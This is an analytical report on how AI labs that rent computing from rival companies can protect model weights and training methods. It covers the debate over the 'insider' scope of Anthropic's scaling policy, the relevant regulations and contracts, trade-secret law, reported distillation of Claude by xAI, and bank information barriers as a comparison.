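If a lab rented an SL5 data center from a competitor, the competitor would still operate it. The standard's protections against insiders would matter most to the lab, and they would have to cover the operator's managers as well as its technicians.

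RAND has since applied the same approach to methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which identifies 44 kinds of attack in nine categories and proposes its own five insight security levels. Methods are harder to secure than weights because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can give away an important idea in a short conversation, such as a support call with the host.

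### The argument that Anthropic was breaking its own policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, made the clearest public argument about keeping model weights on a rival's computers. He published it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude through Microsoft. It concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

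Under that policy, Anthropic protects its stronger models with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales. Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Habryka's argument starts from the premise that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that hold them.

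1. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it had in mind.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are probably in a large number of their ordinary data centers.
3. Anthropic probably can't check for itself who touches the machines there, because the cloud companies control the cameras and the access records.
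4. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its own people could therefore get almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
6. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against espionage by its own hosts, and is probably in breach of its policy.

Habryka said his concern was whether Anthropic's policy meant anything. He didn't think Anthropic had been reckless, and he was unsure whether good security there was even good for the world. He also thought a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. Others in the debate thought that was too high, since the company would have so much to lose if anyone found out.

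It is fairly safe to say that the weights are in the clouds. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms among the places where it offered Claude Opus 4.6, a model that required ASL-3 protection. The listing doesn't prove where every copy runs, but Amazon and Google, at least, probably run the model on their own machines.

The claim that physical access is enough is more open to dispute. One participant said that cloud companies design their systems to prevent this kind of copying, and gave the example of Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed Nitro so that its staff would have no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating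 its protections. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what secure data centers would need, and that most of these measures were not yet standard practice.

Both points can be right. A system like Nitro protects well against a curious or bribed employee, but less well against a decision by the company's leadership to copy the weights, because the same company designs, builds and updates the system. Habryka's argument was about a decision by leadership, and an outside review of the existing design doesn't settle it.

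### How Anthropic's staff replied

Two people from Anthropic responded publicly. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, said Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's approval. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 policy change dealt with the concern.

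Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, himself wrote that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope after the May change. He called this a separate point from Clinton's. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft at current levels of AI capability.

They relied on a change to a footnote, which Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. Before May 14, 2025, ASL-3 security explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Afterwards it excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

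If the host's staff and managers count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic never promised to stop them. Clinton's statement would still be true but much less reassuring, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every cloud without protecting the weights from the cloud company.

### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka answered that "insider" means someone who works for Anthropic. He said he had discussed the policy with five to fifteen people, many with some security background, and none had read it Karnofsky's way. On his understanding, Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100.

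Karnofsky thought the definition of an insider threat used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported a broader meaning. The agency does count some vendors and repair workers as insiders. He also thought it was practical to treat everyone with authorized access as one group, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons.

Karnofsky didn't think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to Claude's weights. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data center's staff clearly have. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the policy differently.

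His last substantive reply narrowed the disagreement. He said he considered partners' employees in scope if they can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details. By that account, the promise covers the host's technicians, but it's still unclear whether it covers an executive who could order them to act, which was the case Habryka had started with.

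The text of the 2025 policy mostly supports Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic listed "internal employees" as one group of attackers and corporate espionage teams as another. It also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment, a rule that would achieve little if everyone working there fell outside the standard. When it explained the May change, it wrote that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model did not much affect the risk. That explanation makes sense if it refers to a lab's own staff, but would be odd if it also covered the staff of three of the largest technology companies in the world.

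The footnote's literal wording supports Karnofsky's reading, since a host's staff do have lasting access to systems that process weights. But companies guard against insiders mainly by choosing, monitoring and dismissing staff, and a tenant can't do any of these with the host's employees.

Even if Habryka was right about the wording, he hadn't shown that Anthropic broke its policy. Whether it did depends on how well the cloud machines are protected against their owners, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to judge. Habryka presented the breach as probable, not certain, and put the chance that a neutral third party would agree with him about the wording at about 75 percent.

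### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but that version did not settle the argument about insiders in the February risk report. Anthropic still says it defends against corporate espionage. Insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights remain outside the scope, and the definition doesn't specify whose employees they are. Anthropic said it excluded them because stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

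The larger change concerns future models. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to stronger security as its models became more capable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that RAND's SL4 now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. They think this weakens Anthropic's future commitments, though they note that it has not lowered any existing protection. They report that Karnofsky argued for the change on the grounds that even ASL-3 had taken a great deal of work and that SL5 isn't currently possible.

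Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends SL4 once AI can automate much of AI research, but only against attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. If Anthropic and SpaceX both joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its own recommendation without defending its weights against SpaceX.

This makes sense because Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes, such as terrorists using a stolen model to make a biological weapon. A rival lab that stole the weights and guarded them well might add little to that danger, but it could still cost Anthropic a large part of its business. A lab that wants to protect its commercial secrets from a host therefore needs more than this kind of safety policy.

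Anthropic is doing some work that would help with both. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms its software runs on, citing the growth of its own data centers and of its "bare-metal" deployments, in which its software runs directly on physical machines (Anthropic, 2026). These goals are part of a longer list of improvements, a strong majority of which it aims to complete by July 2027.

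Anthropic has also built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, cut off from outside networks. It focused mostly on measuring how much this would slow people down, and less on the physical security this would also require. In May, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it was planning to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

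Another prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. A tenant could use something like it to detect a host that tampered with the model, but not one that copied the weights.

### What other labs have committed to

OpenAI, Google and xAI have also published safety frameworks with commitments on weight security. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version described.

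| Lab and version | Commitment on weights | Link to RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop most non-state attackers | SL4 as a recommendation for the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong security controls for models with "High" capability; halt development at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate controls | None |
| Google, September 2025 | Security that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities | SL2 for several risks, and up to SL4 for automated AI research |
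| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | None |

Google was the most specific of the four about RAND's levels. But, like Anthropic, it presented the higher levels as recommendations for the field, arguing that one lab's security does little good if others don't match it. OpenAI described kinds of control, such as access management and independent audits, but did not name a target RAND level. xAI's commitment named non-state attackers, which on a plain reading would cover a commercial rival, but it doesn't address a rival that owns the building.

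These frameworks protect each company's own models. Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, are both hosts. Google's safety framework for Gemini doesn't oblige it to protect Claude's weights from Google, so a tenant has to look for that promise in its cloud contract. The frameworks show what protection these companies consider adequate for their own secrets, and a tenant could reasonably ask for the same.

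### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". A host would count as an external party. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, doesn't specifically mention hosts, and lets each developer decide which attackers to plan for.

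The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A host that copied a model to study it would not trigger that duty, even if the tenant found out. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposes a stricter federal rule, which would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026).

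The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a recognized way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, which must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers it expects. The chapter covers physical infrastructure as well as software. Its measures for unreleased weights include limits on who can enter data centers and, where appropriate, confidential computing. Signatories also agree to report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

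The EU code comes closer than SB 53 to treating the host as a threat, since confidential computing is most useful against whoever operates the machines, but it doesn't list the host as an attacker. A lab could sign the code, set a security goal that covers only criminals and its own employees, and trust its cloud company completely. Anthropic's argument over the word "insider" could easily arise again under the code, because a host's technician could count as an insider or an outside attacker depending on who writes the goal.

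### Has it ever happened?

There is no public case of a host copying a tenant's model weights. The best-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French lab Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of an early customer.

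The Mistral leak is the closer comparison with hosting, because a company had the weights on its own premises under an agreement and one of its employees passed them on. The lab found out because the employee made the model public. A host that copied a rival's model to learn from it would have good reason to keep the copy private.

The absence of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. There may have been no attempt, since Habryka himself estimated that one was unlikely over the following year, and Karnofsky thought the cloud companies wouldn't try. But a theft could also have gone undetected. Even if the host's model closely resembled the tenant's, the resemblance could come from training on the tenant's model's answers, which the host can obtain as an ordinary customer.

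## How far do contracts and trade-secret law deter a host?

Every tenant has a contract with its host, and in the United States it can also sue under trade-secret law. Both can penalize misuse afterwards, but neither prevents a host from reading or copying anything. They therefore protect a tenant only if the host thinks the tenant may find out and the penalty would outweigh the gain.

### What a hosting contract usually contains

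Hosting contracts differ in detail, but most have versions of the same six clauses.

| Clause | What the host usually agrees to | Weakness when the host is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keep the tenant's secrets, and share them only with staff who need them | Usually exempts anything the host already knew or developed by itself |
| Limits on use | Use customer content only to provide the service | Often leaves the host freer with its own measurements and billing records |
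| Audit | Give the tenant reports by outside auditors | Auditors check general security, not what the host's model developers have read |
| Notice of breach | Tell the tenant promptly about unauthorized access | A host that misuses secrets on purpose is unlikely to report itself |
| Damages | Pay for the tenant's losses, up to a limit | Often excludes lost profits |
| Termination | Let the tenant leave after a serious breach, and sometimes on notice | The tenant may have nowhere else to go |

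Confidentiality clauses have a standard exemption for information a company develops independently, because no company wants to give up its own research when a customer is working on the same thing. But the exemption gives a host that has used a tenant's method an obvious defense, which is to claim that it developed the method itself. Some technology contracts also have a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember of the other side's information. This clause would be bad for a lab to accept from a rival, since one engineer can remember the main idea of a training method.

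The big cloud companies' standard terms typically cap most claims at the customer's fees for the past twelve months. For a tenant paying $3.1 billion a month, the cap would be about $37 billion, so it would seldom limit a claim. The terms' exclusion of lost profits would matter more, because a lab whose methods leak loses mainly future sales. Large tenants can negotiate exceptions for breaches of confidentiality, and probably do.

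SpaceX has not filed its agreements with Anthropic, and the confidentiality, audit and breach clauses are not public. Most of what is publicly known about SpaceX's deals concerns ownership. Huxiu's *合计700亿美元：SpaceX正将算力基础转化为现金机器* (2026) reports that Google, like Anthropic, keeps the rights to its content, models and related data. Ownership determines who may sell or license the weights, but not who at the host may look at them or how the tenant would check.

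The Google deal also shows that contracts work well when both sides can check whether a promise was kept. SpaceX had to deliver the agreed number of GPUs by September 30. If it was still short after a one-month grace period, Google could leave at once or take fewer GPUs for a lower fee. Both companies can count GPUs, but a tenant has no similar way to count how many of the host's engineers have read its code.

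Termination can hurt the tenant more than the host. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's notice dates at SpaceX come before much of the replacement capacity arrives. Some $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depended on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or could be terminated, and Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

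A tenant may hesitate to make an accusation it can't prove if it fears that its host will take the machines back. Musk claimed in a post on X that SpaceX could do this if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", according to Fortune (2026). The companies' announcement didn't mention such a right.

### What trade-secret law adds

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in US federal court, even without a contract. Its definition of a trade secret covers financial, business, scientific and technical information, including methods, processes and code, whether or not anyone has written it down. Weights and training recipes would fit, records of failed experiments probably would too, and a lab's customer figures might.

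Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, a trade secret must actually be secret, its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because it is secret. Information that someone memorizes at work can still be a trade secret.

A lab can put its secrets on a rival's machines and still pass the second test. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers who have promised to keep them, and courts require only reasonable precautions. Limits on access, logs and a confidentiality clause would help a lab's case. Careless emails and support calls would weaken it. A host might argue that a lab was careless to leave its weights readable when it could have bought hardware that hides them. That argument is probably weak now, but it would be stronger if such hardware became normal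 for this kind of work.

A host would receive much of a tenant's information lawfully, so the tenant would usually complain about how the host used it. The U.S. Code prohibits using a trade secret without consent if the user acquired it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret or limit its use.

A court can order the host to stop using the secret. It can also award the tenant's actual loss plus any further gain the host made, or a reasonable royalty. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* (University of Iowa), if the host acted willfully and maliciously, the court can award an additional amount of up to twice those damages, plus the tenant's legal fees. The tenant has three years to sue from the time it discovered, or should have discovered, the misuse.

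Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime. An individual can go to prison for up to ten years, and a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. The prison term may do more than the fine to discourage an employee whose managers suggest looking at a tenant's files.

### Why proof is hard

Trade-secret law deliberately allows a company to discover another company's secret independently. The U.S. Code excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and other lawful means from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Without this rule, the first company to find a method could stop everyone else from using it, and a trade secret would be stronger than a patent and could last much longer.

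Weights are easier to protect under this rule than methods. Two labs that train models separately will almost never end up with the same billions of numbers, so a copy of the tenant's weights on the host's own systems would be close to proof of copying, though the tenant would still have to get those systems searched. Labs can more easily arrive at the same method independently, because many of them read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers, and try to solve the same problems.

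A resemblance between a host's model and a tenant's method can be weak evidence of theft, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its host has taken a particular method, and the host then releases a model that plainly uses it. If the host had a 50 percent chance of finding the method independently, the probability of theft rises only to about 10 percent, which is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5). If the host had a 2 percent chance of finding it independently, the probability rises to about 72 percent. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a resemblance is convincing only when the method is so unusual that the host was very unlikely to find it independently.

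A trade-secret plaintiff faces difficulties well before trial. xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former xAI employees had taken secrets to their new jobs there. It then rewrote its complaint to explain what the secrets were, how it had protected them, and how OpenAI had allegedly acquired and used them. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* argues that the Act demands the most detail on these points.

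Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused and said xAI should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed the case again, without leave to amend. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

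A tenant would have a stronger starting point than xAI had, because the host had access to the secrets and owed a duty to protect them. Many US courts let a plaintiff argue misappropriation from access and similarity together. But the tenant would still need facts about what the host's model developers did, and those facts are in the host's records. A plaintiff normally sees such records only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive dismissal.

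A contract could partly address this by requiring the host to keep dated records of its own model research and to let an independent expert inspect them if the tenant has a reasonable suspicion. It could also require the host to show how it arrived at a disputed method. An honest host would benefit too, since it could clear itself without showing its research to a competitor. No lab has announced such a term.

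### Would a host risk its rent?

A common argument is that none of this matters much, because a host earns so much from its tenants that it would never risk the rent. The argument can be tested with a simple formula. A host that cares only about money is deterred if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L is what the host loses if caught, and G is what it gains from the secret. The host keeps G either way, so anything a court takes back counts as part of L.

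Anthropic's rent at SpaceX will be about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Nobody outside SpaceX can know what Anthropic's secrets would be worth to it, so the $3 billion gain used here is invented for illustration. If Anthropic left and the capacity stood empty for three months, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion. That loss would deter SpaceX if p, the chance of being caught, were above 3 ÷ 9.3, or about 32 percent. If SpaceX re-rented the capacity after one month, it would lose only $3.1 billion, and p would have to be above about 97 percent. If it found a new tenant in less than about 29 days, the lost rent would not deter it even with certain detection.

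SpaceX has argued that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer. On May 29, 2026, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement publicly. Companies must file even an ordinary commercial contract if their business substantially depends on it. SpaceX replied on June 1 that its business did not substantially depend on the agreement. Its letter, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was so scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

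The statement was useful to SpaceX, which wanted to keep the agreements private, and it may have been too optimistic. It is also out of date, because the monthly rate has since grown to about two and a half times the June figure, and far fewer companies could take over that much capacity. By the third quarter, Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's biggest customer, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

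The notice period helps SpaceX, though. If Anthropic leaves on 90 days' notice, it presumably keeps paying while SpaceX looks for a new tenant, so the capacity might not stand empty. Anthropic could avoid those payments only if its contract let it leave immediately after a breach, and it would then have to show that a breach had occurred.

Damages and lost reputation make the threat stronger. If a court ordered SpaceX to pay back the $3 billion gain and added the maximum of twice that amount, SpaceX would owe $9 billion. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the expected award is $4.5 billion. The cost of lost reputation is harder to estimate, but one way is to assume that Google also leaves, taking its $920 million a month, and that both companies' capacity sits unused for six months because other labs stay away.

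| What SpaceX loses if caught | L | p must be above |
|---|---|---|
| One month's rent | $3.1 billion | 97 percent |
| Three months' rent | $9.3 billion | 32 percent |
| One month's rent and expected damages | $7.6 billion | 39 percent |
| Three months' rent and expected damages | $13.8 billion | 22 percent |
| Six months' rent from Anthropic and Google, and expected damages | $28.6 billion | 10 percent |

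The last row applies only if the theft becomes public and other labs believe it. A tenant that only suspects theft might leave quietly, or not leave at all. If the chance that Anthropic would give up the capacity is only 50 percent, the threshold for three months' rent doubles to about 65 percent.

The size of the gain matters just as much. If Anthropic's secrets saved a host $10 billion, close to the $9.7 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on research in the first half of 2026, losing three months' rent would not deter the host even if it were certain to be caught. Damages rise with the gain but lost rent does not, so the court case becomes the main deterrent when a secret is this valuable. Under the same assumptions as before, three months' rent and expected damages together would deter the host only if p were above about 41 percent.

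Nobody has published an estimate of p. It is probably highest for theft of weights, which would involve several people, any of whom might later change jobs or report it. It may be close to zero for a manager who glances at a tenant's usage records before planning a product. The rent argument therefore holds up fairly well for theft of weights, but poorly for small, repeated uses of information the host already has.

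### What xAI reportedly did with Claude

The formula treats a host as a single, careful decision-maker, but its employees may not act that way. The best public evidence about SpaceX comes from Grace Kay's June 2026 report for The Information, *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*. Citing six people involved with the work, Kay described a long "cat-and-mouse game" in which xAI used Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, even after Anthropic had cut off its access.

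According to Huxiu's account of the report, xAI spent months training its coding models directly on Claude's answers. In January, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic had ended their access. Some engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those too. Two people said xAI had also reached Claude through an intermediary, Blackbox AI, as recently as mid-May, after Anthropic had announced its deal with SpaceX.

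Separate evidence supports the account of the January cut-off. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* reports that the journalist Kylie Robison published an email in which Wu told staff the change was "both bad and good news" because it would hurt productivity but push xAI to build its own coding tools. The email shows that xAI's staff relied on Claude to write code. The claim that xAI trained models on Claude's answers comes from Kay's unnamed sources.

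Musk has not confirmed that claim. He told a court in 2026 that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok and that this was standard in the industry, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. When Kay's report appeared, neither Musk nor xAI had said how extensively xAI had used Anthropic's technology.

Any customer could attempt this kind of copying without owning any of the lab's machines. Anthropic told US senators that the Qwen lab at the Chinese company Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

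Training on a model's answers also gives a competitor less than a host could take, because the answers don't contain the weights or the training recipe. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) notes that generated code can still carry over a model's style, problem-solving patterns and implementation choices. Anthropic sends Claude's answers to its customers, so the answers are not secret in the way the weights are. Its terms forbid customers to train competing models on them. A claim would rest mainly on those terms, although using fake accounts might count as misrepresentation under trade-secret law.

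Kay's report is therefore not evidence that SpaceX has looked at anything on the machines it rents to Anthropic. But if it is accurate, some xAI engineers ignored a clear refusal from a competitor, and a confidentiality clause relies on the same people to respect a similar restriction. In that case, Anthropic could see the accounts in its own records and close them, whereas at Colossus, SpaceX would hold many of the records that could show misuse.

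The reported conduct does not seem to have hurt xAI much. Anthropic signed with xAI's parent company about four months after cutting xAI off. Anthropic may not have known everything in Kay's report by then, but a lab that badly needs computing capacity can't easily punish a host for past behavior.

### Musk's assurances

Musk has made several public promises to Anthropic. On May 28 he wrote that SpaceX would not leave the company "hanging" but might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*.

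Musk went further on July 9, after another X user wrote that Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. He replied that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", which he now considered the leader in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He said he would never cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly, even as a competitor", and that this wasn't his style. He also said that Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to competitors, and that SpaceX launched rival satellite systems without raising its prices or imposing unfair terms, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk made a striking reversal in his public stance on Anthropic*.

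Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) expresses some doubt about Musk's word, noting that he has also fought his rivals aggressively and sued OpenAI. It presents SpaceX's financial interest in the deal as a better guarantee.

Musk promised that SpaceX would not suddenly take away the machines Anthropic uses, but he made no promise about what SpaceX's staff might learn from them. His promise was also a post on X, which gives Anthropic little that it could enforce in court. Tesla's sharing of its patents and chargers is a poor guide to how SpaceX would treat a competitor's secrets, because that technology was Tesla's own. Satellite launches are a closer comparison, since SpaceX has to handle a competitor's hardware, but a launch company has the satellite for only weeks and doesn't need to know how its software works. SpaceX will have Anthropic's work on its machines until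 at least 2027.

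## How do banks keep clients' secrets from their own traders, and how well does it work?

A contract binds the host company but usually lets the host decide which employees see a tenant's secrets. Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because one bank often advises companies and also trades their shares.

When a company hires a bank to advise it on buying a smaller competitor, the bank's advisers learn the price and the likely date weeks or months ahead. The competitor's shares will probably jump when the news comes out. If the bank's traders hear about the plan, they can buy shares cheaply from people who don't know about it, and their buying may raise the price the bank's client has to pay.

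Lawmakers can forbid one firm to both handle clients' secrets and trade. The United States separated commercial banks from investment banks in 1933, largely because of such conflicts of interest, and ended the separation in 1999 (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, *Know Your Customer*). After the 2008 financial crisis, the Volcker Rule banned US banks with insured deposits from trading on their own account, except as market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade. The EU debated a similar ban but didn't adopt it. A firm that still does both relies on an information barrier, which is a set of rules, separations and checks meant to keep one department from using another's secrets.

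### The parts of a barrier

Banks sort their departments into a private side, which regularly handles clients' secrets, and a public side, which trades and sells. The private side usually works in rooms that traders' key cards don't open, and only the people working on a deal can open its files.

A compliance team called the control room keeps track of the secrets. When advisers start on a deal, they tell the control room, which can put the company on a watch list or a restricted list. The watch list is confidential, so traders carry on as usual while the control room checks their trades in the company's shares. The restricted list goes to the traders, who must then stop or limit their trading in those shares. Stopping all trades is safer, but traders can infer from a sudden ban that something is about to happen, so a bank may prefer the watch list until the news is public.

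Sometimes the advisers need a trader's help, for example to judge what price investors would accept. The control room can approve a wall-crossing, in which the trader learns the secret and the bank records who was told and when. The trader then does not trade the affected shares until the news is public. Sacks and Blau (2024), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, count written policies, wall-crossing procedures and the two lists among the minimum elements of an effective barrier.

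Compliance staff also search trading records for suspicious timing. They may look for an account that is trading a company's shares for the first time, or one that trades in several companies on the watch list.

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to write, maintain and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, meaning facts that the public doesn't know and that would matter to an investor. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places similar duties on registered investment advisers. A firm can break these rules by failing to maintain adequate safeguards, even if nobody trades on a secret.

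The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on inside information. Under Article 9, a bank may still trade a company's shares while another department holds inside information about that company, if effective internal arrangements keep the information from the traders.

Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012) examined these barriers at 19 brokerage firms, including six of the largest, according to *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012). They found that much of the contact between the two sides was informal and unrecorded, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary in *Broker-Dealer Concepts*. At some firms, senior executives classed as "above the wall" received secrets with no record or monitoring, and many of them also managed sales and trading. Some firms told traders a secret for business reasons and then did not specifically review their trading.

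The examiners noted that some IT and operations groups serving the private side lacked physical barriers, and that some firms didn't review their IT staff's emails. At an AI host, IT and operations staff have the closest access to a tenant's secrets.

### When the operator of the market also trades in it

A dark pool resembles AI hosting more closely than an ordinary bank does. It is a private trading platform that hides customers' orders from the rest of the market. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares might use one because other traders who saw the order could sell first and push the price down. The operator's computers hold every order, and some operators also trade for themselves. Those operators compete with customers who depend on their equipment, as Google does when it hosts Claude and sells Gemini.

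US law calls dark pools and similar platforms alternative trading systems. Under the SEC's *Regulation ATS* (1998), the operator may give access to customers' confidential trading information only to employees who run the system or are responsible for its compliance with the rules. It must also control its employees' personal trading and have procedures for checking that staff follow the safeguards. The operator has to keep time-stamped records of orders and let regulators inspect its premises, systems and records. The SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) required every operator to put its safeguards in writing. The SEC has said that it meant the rule to prevent the use of information about customers' orders as well as its disclosure, which matters because an operator that competes with its customers could misuse the information without disclosing it to anyone.

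#### Pipeline

Pipeline Trading Systems opened a dark pool in 2004 and advertised it as a refuge from "predators", traders who try to detect large orders and trade ahead of them. When a customer placed an order, an orange light showed other customers only that someone wanted to trade that stock. Pipeline didn't tell customers that its parent company owned a trading firm that was on one side of most trades. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), this firm took part in 97.5 percent of the pool's volume in its first four months and about 80 percent up to the end of 2009.

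The affiliate's traders tried to guess whether a customer was buying or selling, traded the same way on other markets, and then filled the customer's order. Pipeline had assured customers that affiliates would have no access to their order or trade data. The SEC found that Pipeline occasionally gave the affiliate such data after trades were complete. Pipeline also gave the affiliate a data connection that showed exactly when each light went on and off, and told it how Pipeline policed abusive trading.

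The research director who had done most to design the pool also managed the affiliate until 2006. In *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges* (2011), the SEC faulted Pipeline for giving this person access to customers' confidential information but did not allege any attempt to exploit it. The affiliate's traders got most of their advantage by combining small signals with knowledge of how the system worked. A host's model developers could do something similar with telemetry, without reading a tenant's files.

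#### ITG's Project Omega

ITG publicly called itself an "agency-only" broker, meaning that it traded only for customers. In 2010 it secretly started a desk called Project Omega to trade for itself. The SEC (2015) found that ITG's compliance department wrote to the executive in charge twice that spring, forbidding the desk to see customers' orders.

But the executive also kept managing the dark pool, with access to its customers' confidential information. Another member of the team still spent 75 to 80 percent of the working week in an old job, improving the trading software that customers used. The developers' separate office was on the same floor as their former colleagues. Across the company, at least 140 employees could see confidential information about the pool's customers, including three hourly interns.

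The desk got its live view of customers' orders by connecting to a software tool that ITG's sales and support teams used, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2015). For eight months, the desk bought or sold on other markets ahead of customers' orders, then traded against those customers in ITG's own pool. It traded about 1.3 billion shares in all.

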